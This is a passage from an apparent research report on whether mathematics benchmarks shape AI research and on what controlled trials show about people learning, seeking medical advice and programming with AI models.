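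OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship as those talks were beginning, and Anthropic and the organisers soon agreed to part ways. Quanta does not report the companies' reasons, so their departures do not establish that they lose interest when the goal is understanding. Organisers can set understanding as a target for people working with AI, as this episode shows, but it would be hard to benchmark automatically because judging whether a new proof is clearer than an old one takes a skilled reader.

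### Rules for releasing results

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has done more than any other body to set rules for AI companies. OpenAI first approached some of its members about joining an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited others to join. The nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Gowers, who did not. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The group can advise any company but cannot compel it to do anything.

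In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without giving details. AGMAI asked mathematicians how the company should release the results, and over 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. It then asks companies that continue anyway to release significant results responsibly. The group's reasoning rests on an old norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. AI has made it possible to publish an argument that nobody has understood, checked or taken responsibility for.

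OpenAI continued, and a week later it published the 372 groups of results, saying it had drawn on the group's advice in deciding how. It put the papers in a public repository with procedures for revisions and citations, added Lean versions of many proofs, and disclosed how many problems it had tried and roughly how much computing each result took, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences to study major results produced by AI, and to improve the writing and citations in future releases.

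These steps make the results easier to check than to understand. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of them have a complete Lean certificate, but only ten came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A mathematician who wanted to know how the model found one of the other proofs, or what it had tried without success, had only the finished paper to consult.

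## Publication records: do benchmarks steer what gets researched?

The medallists worried that rewarding solved problems would distort mathematics. Critics of AI research make a similar complaint about benchmarks. They argue that researchers judge progress by benchmark scores, and that publications, jobs and investment go to those who raise them. They say this leads researchers to choose questions that have a benchmark and neglect others, including most questions about how AI affects people.

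Economic models of incentives predict that even an accurate benchmark can draw effort away from more useful work. Counts of papers, datasets and company reports give some idea of whether this has happened.

### How scores became the test of progress

Benchmarks began as a way for a funder to check on researchers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one of the main funders of early AI research. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Promises like this kept failing, and after deep cuts in government funding, DARPA's staff had to work out whether researchers were making progress.

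In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data and were scored on data their systems had not seen. The method later spread to the whole field. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, calls it the "iron rule" of machine learning that a new method earns acceptance mainly by beating the best previous score.

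Even critics of shared benchmarks acknowledge their advantages. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, point out that when a rich institution pays to collect and label a dataset, poorer ones can use it too. A single agreed metric also lets researchers see at once whether a new method is better, without waiting for peer review or for theorists to agree. Koch and colleagues credit these advantages with helping to make machine learning a field of unusually rapid discovery.

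The best example is CASP, a challenge in which researchers have competed since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that did far better on it than any earlier method. Biologists wanted the shapes themselves, so a better CASP score had a direct value that a better AIME score lacks. CASP is a good argument for shared benchmarks, but it doesn't show that mathematics is the right subject for one.

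### Papers crowd onto a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how far research concentrated on a few datasets between 2015 and 2020. They used Papers With Code, a website that records which datasets each paper uses, and analysed 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if papers on a task use every dataset equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. For a task with n datasets, where x<sub>i</sub> is the number of times papers use dataset i, it is

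G = Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (2(n − 1) Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose papers on some task use one dataset 17 times and four others twice each. The differences add up to 120, the denominator is 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, and G is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 over the five years, after adjusting for the size and age of each task.

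Researchers were still making new datasets. In the median task, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use were made for that task. But papers used a dataset borrowed from another task 57.8 percent of the time, so researchers often chose a well-known dataset over one built for their task. Only 7.49 percent of papers on image generation reported tests on datasets designed for it.

Research on language, the branch that produced today's chatbots, was an exception. Concentration there rose more slowly, if at all, and researchers on the median task used borrowed datasets only 27.4 percent of the time. The records also stop in 2020 and cover only tasks that already had datasets, so they show researchers crowding together within subjects but omit questions that never got a dataset.

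In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) went through more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, noting which qualities the writers presented as desirable. Performance was among those qualities in 96 percent of the papers, while none of the papers mentioned autonomy or justice.

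They also looked at how each paper justified its project and found that 68 percent mentioned no societal need, while only 4 percent carefully explained how the work met one. Possible harm went unmentioned in 98 percent of the papers. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 percent.

Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, so their figures describe what the field admired rather than what a typical researcher wrote. Their annotators agreed only moderately on the values in individual papers, but agreed more on whether a paper mentioned society's needs. A paper may still serve those needs without mentioning them; a faster training method, for instance, could improve medical software. Performance would probably top the list of values in any engineering field, with or without leaderboards.

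### Who controls the benchmarks

Koch and colleagues also found that twelve institutions, most of them Western, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded solely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

FrontierMath raised the same issue in mathematics. OpenAI paid for the whole benchmark and had access to almost all the questions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, a month after launching the benchmark and right after OpenAI had advertised o3 partly by its FrontierMath score. Epoch AI apologised after many people complained about the lack of transparency.

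Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together allow a score on some questions to predict a model's results on similar ones. The questions must be independent of the model, each must be drawn at random from the same population, and there must be enough of them. A developer that can read the questions may break the first condition even without training on them, for example by collecting training problems that resemble them. The disclosure does not show that OpenAI did this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the corrected Tier 4, which would be surprising if the test strongly favoured its sponsor.

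Funding can also influence research without any cheating. DARPA paid for tests to judge other people's systems, while OpenAI paid for a test that its own models would take. When a company funds a mathematics test, it gives other developers another one to compete on.

Leaderboard operators have some control too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, using data from January 2024 to April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers and 2 million comparisons between answers. It found that the operators had let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have overstated their quality, just as the best of ten AIME results does.

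The site also gave some companies more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all user prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Many of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began their study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and their numbers are based on a large amount of data. They recommended that the operators publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Their study is good evidence that companies care about rankings, because testing 27 versions takes effort, but it does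 not show what, if anything, the companies neglected as a result.

### What companies report when they release a model

Technical reports show which results developers think are worth publishing. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the benchmarks in the reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. (This is not the Zhu who studied how benchmark scores rise together.) The table gives some of their counts.

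| Benchmark | What it tests | Models reporting it | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 61 | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 56 | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | General academic knowledge | 47 | 40% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 36 | 31% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 27 | 23% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 10 | 9% |
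| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 9 | 8% |

Developers were nearly seven times as likely to report results on a school mathematics competition as on a test based on paid work. Part of the difference arose because GDPval appeared only in autumn 2025, so developers could not have reported it for earlier models. GSM8K's low count shows that developers drop old tests, but in mathematics they moved to a harder one, so the subject stayed prominent.

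Zhu and colleagues grade each benchmark's "health" by how well it separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement and how many capable models report it. AIME 2025 ranks 16th of 158 because it does well on the first and third criteria, although leading models have almost reached the maximum score. None of the criteria measures whether anyone needs the skill being tested, so a benchmark could rank highly even if that skill were of no use to the public.

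Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checks which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models. It uses two lists of nine benchmarks each. One covers capabilities, including AIME and FrontierMath, and the other covers what the report calls responsible AI, such as bias, attempts to manipulate people and resistance to misuse. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on the capability list and five of 63 on the responsible AI list. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two of those five.

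Stanford HAI notes that companies test for such problems internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The contrast also depends on how the tests are sorted. SimpleQA is on the responsible AI list, and developers reported SimpleQA results for nearly a quarter of the models in Zhu and colleagues' larger sample. Companies may be more willing to publish a responsible AI result when the quality it measures also helps sell the product, as factual accuracy does.

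Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reading 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret.

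Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8 percent of the developers' reports mentioned the labour behind the data. Among 16 sampled developers, Google had the highest average for its release reports, at 1.30, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic.

The gap between developers and outsiders results partly from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for studies of these topics, and a paper devoted to bias will naturally describe its test of bias in more detail than a company report that has to cover everything about a model. The change over time is more informative because it compares each company with itself. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for its latest. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines.

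A score on this scale shows only that a company published something, not that its test was good. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in model cards, the documents developers publish with their models. The cards for 288 models mentioned information security and those for 183 mentioned harmful bias, but often only as a general warning, without describing how anyone had tested for these risks.

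Reuel and colleagues' seven topics are all possible harms or costs. They left out effects on trust, inequality and jobs because those depend on how people use a model. A company whose careful trial showed that its model helped children learn to read would still get zero on every topic. The counts therefore show how little companies publish about the harms of their models but do not measure what they publish about the benefits.

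### Effects that are hard to measure

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, apply the argument about benchmarks to government policy. Most effects of AI on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so researchers produce more evidence about the effects that are easy to study. A government that acts only on strong evidence will then neglect the harder ones, however serious they are.

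Their example is bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make insulting statements about a group of people. Subtler differences in how a model describes people from different groups are much harder to detect, and they persist after such training. Someone who tested only for insults would conclude that the problem was solved.

Casper and colleagues were responding to calls for caution about regulation. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues don't dispute the value of evidence, but they argue that governments should first pass rules that help people to find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

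The same reasoning applies to benefits. OpenAI could publish Astra's score on Tier 4 on the day it announced the model. Finding out whether pupils who use Astra understand fractions better a year later requires a comparison group and a school willing to take part. Officials who judge AI by its best-documented achievements will therefore hear a lot about mathematics. But people can claim that an unmeasured effect is as large as they like, so when a benefit is hard to measure, researchers should try harder to measure it rather than assume it exists.

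Difficulty also only partly explains what companies leave out. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. The interviewees said sensitive content got the most attention because tests for it were relatively easy to define and companies feared embarrassment. Good methods for studying labour conditions or privacy hardly existed.

Energy use and emissions are easier to quantify, and developers used to report them. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. One interviewee said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that companies often ran social evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business figures or were required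 by regulation.

BBQ, a benchmark for bias, has existed since 2021, but most of the developers in Stanford HAI's comparison did not report results on it. This weakens the claim that questions are neglected because they lack a benchmark. A new test of AI's effects on people might also go unreported unless customers or regulators ask for the results.

### Replacing one goal with several

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts with the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, but researchers disagree about the details. OpenAI defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems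 that could earn at least $100 billion in profits.

One problem they describe is the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or rewards rather than its merit. Their examples include chasing top scores on popular benchmarks. They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If the field insists on one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

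When the goal is as vague as general intelligence, doing well on almost any hard test can count as progress, and mathematics supplies very hard tests that a computer can mark. If the goal were to miss fewer cancers, a gain on a mathematics benchmark would matter only to the extent that it helped doctors or their software find cancers.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer the objection that researchers could simply define AGI better. They accept that some have tried, but argue that AGI appeals to people because it offers a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully it is defined. But they go too far in saying that chasing scores has no engineering, scientific or societal justification. Training on mathematics has improved programming in several experiments, and most of the skill that models showed on GSM8K carried over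 to new problems.

Several goals would also require several measures, and researchers would have to use them. Koch and colleagues found that researchers kept making new datasets for their own tasks but tested on old ones. They therefore doubt that calling for more datasets is enough, and want funding for people at poorer institutions to build good ones. Even then, researchers and reviewers would have to treat results on the new datasets as worth publishing.

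### What the records can show about cause

People tend to build benchmarks for subjects that already interest them, so researchers could be crowding around a benchmark even if it didn't draw them to the subject. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks let a few institutions shape the research agenda, but say that proving this is beyond the scope of their study.

Mathematical answers that a computer can check are just as useful for reinforcement learning as for building benchmarks, so developers would have a good reason to train on mathematics even without leaderboards. The ease of checking could therefore explain both the benchmarks and much of the research.

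A better study would compare similar subjects, only one of which got a benchmark. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on each of two subjects, and a charity happens to fund a benchmark for the first. Three years later, they publish 180 papers a year on the first subject and 150 on the second. If the two subjects would otherwise have grown equally, the benchmark added 30 papers a year.

That would show that benchmarks attract research, but not that they cause neglect. The 30 papers could come from people new to the field, in which case no other subject lost researchers. To show neglect, the study would have to track individual researchers and what they stopped working on.

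The closest historical case is DARPA's change of policy in the late 1980s, because the agency imposed a new scoring method on researchers who had not chosen it. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit the policy with encouraging the move from symbolic AI, in which programmers write down rules, to machine learning, in which systems learn from data. But DARPA also offered funding, and the method came with public data, so it is hard to tell how much of the move was due to the scoring.

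## Controlled experiments: what happens when people use the models

Publication records cannot show what researchers would have done without benchmarks. A randomised trial avoids this kind of problem by choosing at random who gets an AI model, which spreads keen and bored students roughly evenly between the two groups. If the groups are large enough and their results later differ, the model is the most likely cause.

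Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't is much less reliable than a controlled experiment. Struggling pupils may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help, which would make the chatbot look harmful in such a comparison even if it helped them.

Trials are slow, because researchers have to recruit people, wait for the outcome and publish the results. They also lose realism, because every participant has to face the same task under the same conditions. Researchers therefore often replace a real illness with a written description of one, or a school year with 15 minutes. Some trials measure users' mood and dependence, or persuasion and group discussion, which matter for proposals to measure well-being and public deliberation. The trials most directly relevant to mathematics and its hoped-for benefits are about learning, medical advice and programming.

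### A mathematics tutor in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

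One group practised with only their books and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions to give hints rather than answers. The instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

| Average score, in percent | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
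|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tutor | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Each tutor's score is the first group's average plus the tutor's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and had no detectable effect on exam scores. But students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam scores.

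Both tutors used the same model, so they would have had the same score on any mathematical benchmark. But the model's mathematical skill did matter during practice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times with the message "What is the answer?" It was right only 51 percent of the time. They then compared the problems it usually solved with those it usually got wrong.

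Their estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points on problems it always solved, about as much as GPT Tutor did, and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. On the matching exam problems, the estimated losses were 3.5 and 6.4 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arithmetic errors, which made only 8 percent of GPT Base's answers wrong, may have lowered exam scores more, but the evidence for that is weak.

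A model that was better at mathematics would therefore have helped these students a great deal while they were using it, but there is little sign that it would have helped them in the exam. The researchers think students asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, so they got less practice solving problems themselves.

### Does help during practice carry over?

The loss in the exam is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to each tutor, and only 13 classrooms got GPT Base. Students in the same class tend to do well or badly together, so assigning 13 whole classes provides much less information than assigning the same number of students individually. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed the data with methods designed for small numbers of groups and concluded that the data do not support the claim of a loss. It also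 points out that six of the 13 classrooms had teachers who taught no class in another group, which makes the tutor's effect hard to separate from the teacher's.

Even without the loss, practice scores in the trial were a poor guide to learning, since a 36-point gain in practice led to no gain on the exam. The exam came only minutes after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what the students remembered a month later.

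In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave adults fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone, and they skipped problems nearly twice as often.

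Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 with the assistant, so more weak performers remained in the assistant group. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone on easy problems before introducing the assistant. The scores were 71 and 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76 versus 89 percent.

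The participants earned a flat fee whether or not they answered correctly, so they had less reason than a student to keep trying. Liu and colleagues also tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts a day.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite at Middlebury College in the United States. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half the laboratories allowed AI, with a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o on each computer. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI averaged 7.2 points more than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their new, unaided essays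 higher.

The difference may be due to the task. People learn to multiply fractions mostly by doing it, so an assistant that supplies the answers takes away their practice. Someone learning about carbon capture needs explanations, which a chatbot can provide. Students in the AI group spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information.

Both studies also found better results among people who used AI to understand the material than among people who had it do the work. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. At Middlebury, the gains faded for students who had ChatGPT write for them, though there were only about seven such students, judging by the reported percentages.

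However, people chose how to use the assistant, so differences in their results may reflect who they were rather than how they used it. In the fractions experiment, people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the group without an assistant. Neither group had received help, so the 12-point gap probably reflects what kind of person ignores an available assistant. Some of the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may have the same cause.

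A stronger test also randomly assigns how people work. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, did this in March 2026 with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All used the same mathematics website, with videos, exercises and worked solutions. Some also got an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. A separate draw decided who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a rule meant to make copying pointless.

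Pupils with the AI tutor attempted fewer questions and took longer on each, but they needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. A week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those who had had the tutor scored about three points higher on the question matching the first exercise they had practised, and essentially the same on the corresponding question from a topic they had not practised. The gain is only marginally significant, though it is roughly as large as the benefit of practising at all, and the comparison was with a good website.

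Another way to discourage copying is to put a teacher between the model and the pupil. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a British trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI mathematics tutor, and approved the vast majority of its draft messages without editing them. The paper says that measuring substantive, longer-term effects on learning will require a different approach.

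Studies have also tested how well adults work without AI after using it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers worked better without AI after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

### Medical advice for the public

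Doctors and patients usually want the right answer immediately, whereas a student wants to learn, so a knowledgeable model should help them more directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

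The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the relevant conditions appeared at each stage, from the model to the user.

| At least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
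| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with one, which implies that roughly 45 percent of those without one succeeded. The models alone chose the correct next step in 56.3 percent of cases, while people did so in about 43 percent, with or without a chatbot.

The first drop in the table happened because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. The second drop happened because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, which is only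 slightly better. Sometimes the model gave bad advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two kinds of test without human participants would have missed this. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in some cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20 percent of its users got right. The researchers then replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients. These named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to the human results on this measure.

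The participants worked from written scenarios and weren't ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a paragraph can convey, and may also be frightened. Bean and colleagues chose scenarios to protect people from harm, and they recommend more realistic trials only once the models succeed at these.

### When no patient is involved

King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors in the comparison scored 19.9 percent, but they were generalists who had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

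Microsoft's newer study, published in *Science* in October 2026, was fairer to the doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), physicians with reference materials got 36 percent of the very hard cases right and MAI-DxO got 83 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47 percent and MAI-DxO 80 percent. These large gaps on realistic medical problems are good evidence that AI can now reason through a written case better than a generalist can.

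Both the physicians and MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The Oxford users went wrong by forgetting to mention symptoms, misunderstanding questions or ignoring the diagnosis. None of this happens in a simulated case, so a system could do very well in Microsoft's study and still fail as an adviser to the public. A hospital that wanted MAI-DxO to advise its doctors would need another trial comparing doctors with and without it. In earlier research that Bean and colleagues cite, radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and worse than the AI alone.

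### Experienced programmers

Programming improved most reliably when researchers trained small models on mathematics, so programmers are a natural group in which to look for a benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, so each developer's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it.

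Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. One participant's essay on domenic.me gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 2 to 40 percent. The result covers only experts working on code they knew very well, so a tool had less to add.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) announced in February that the new data gave an unreliable signal. More and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. Suppose half of all developers save 40 percent of their time with AI and the other half save 10 percent, so the average saving is 25 percent. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the trial will measure a saving of 10 percent.

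Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than the earlier estimates suggested, though the data were very weak evidence of how much. The refusals are also evidence, since few people would turn down paid work to keep a tool that they disliked and that slowed them down. But the refusals may partly reflect comfort, and the Turkish students misjudged their own learning, which is a reason not to treat users' enthusiasm as a measure of benefit.

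### Scoring the person and the model together

In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed redesigning ordinary benchmarks around users, an approach they called "centaur evaluations". *UpBench* (2025) summarises the idea as having people and AI systems solve tasks together, instead of testing a model alone, so that the result measures how much the system adds to what people can do.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compares how accurately two models answered 396 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with how accurately people answered them alone and after a conversation with a model. The dataset includes 7,336 of these conversations. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the gap was significant in several subjects, including mathematics. Mathematics questions have definite right answers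 in both settings, but in a conversation the user also has to ask the question and use the reply.

These three scores allow two comparisons. If people do better with the model than alone, it is helping them. If the model does better alone than with people, their involvement is lowering its performance. Leaving people out is possible for a program that a computer can test, but not for medical advice, because only the patient knows the symptoms.

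Human trials are slow, so developers would like to replace the people with simulated users. The Oxford trial suggests that ordinary models are poor substitutes. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their own data, which raised the correlation between its predictions and real results on new questions by more than 20 points. Such a simulator still needs real conversations to learn from, and it would need new ones as models and users' habits change.

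A joint score can also become a target. A developer could raise students' scores on practice problems by building an assistant that hands out answers as quickly as possible, so an evaluation of learning has to include what people can do later without the model. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* centers on this distinction between assisted and later unassisted performance, and recounts an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some trained with a simulated AI that was right about most cases but always wrong about one difficult kind. After the researchers removed the AI, those students carried over its mistake, getting 26 percent of that kind wrong, compared with 1 percent for students who had trained without it.

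*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations involving people raise difficulties but calls them surmountable. Paying participants, at least, need not be expensive. Liu and colleagues paid theirs less than $4,000 in total across three experiments, while GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at unsolved Erdős problems cost more than $220,000.

### Old models and inexperienced users

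Trial results are often for models that few people still use. In the Turkish school trial, GPT-4 got half of the problems wrong, whereas GPT-6 Astra solves research problems. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers had replaced all three models by the time the paper appeared. People who have talked to chatbots every day for two years have probably also learned to give them more detail.

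This objection is strong against any particular number. Nobody should cite the 19 percent slowdown, for example, as a fact about programmers in December 2026. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they say it is unclear whether better models will do better with real users or only widen the gap between how the models perform alone and how they perform with users. A model that asks more questions could recover the symptoms that users leave out, and one that gives a single clear recommendation could help users who cannot choose between several. The models already had the medical knowledge, so either change might matter more than adding to it.

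The objection is weaker against the findings on learning. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 had every solution in advance, so its mathematics was in effect perfect, and people still did worse once they lost access to it. More experience with chatbots may not help either, if people learn from it that asking for the answer works.

Researchers can shorten the delay by keeping a trial's materials and rerunning it with each new model. The Oxford scenarios and the doctors' answers can be reused, and the Tennessee website assigns pupils to groups automatically when they log in. But measuring the effect of a year of AI tutoring still takes at least a year. For longer periods, researchers have to use other evidence, such as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes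 that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Without random assignment, it relies on comparing problems that AI could easily solve with problems it could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

None of these trials isolates the effect of a model's mathematical skill on its users, because none gave people two models that differed only in that skill. A school could come close by randomly assigning pupils to no tutor, a tutor using an older model, or a tutor using a newer model with the same instructions. The difference between the two tutored groups' scores on an exam taken a month later without AI would show how much more pupils learned with the newer model.

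## Records of use and surveys: what people do with AI and what they want from it

Researchers set the tasks in trials, but in everyday use people choose their own, and few ask a chatbot to solve Olympiad problems. The economist Tyler Cowen wants measures of AI progress to reflect everyday use. In Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, he suggests a method like that of a consumer price index.

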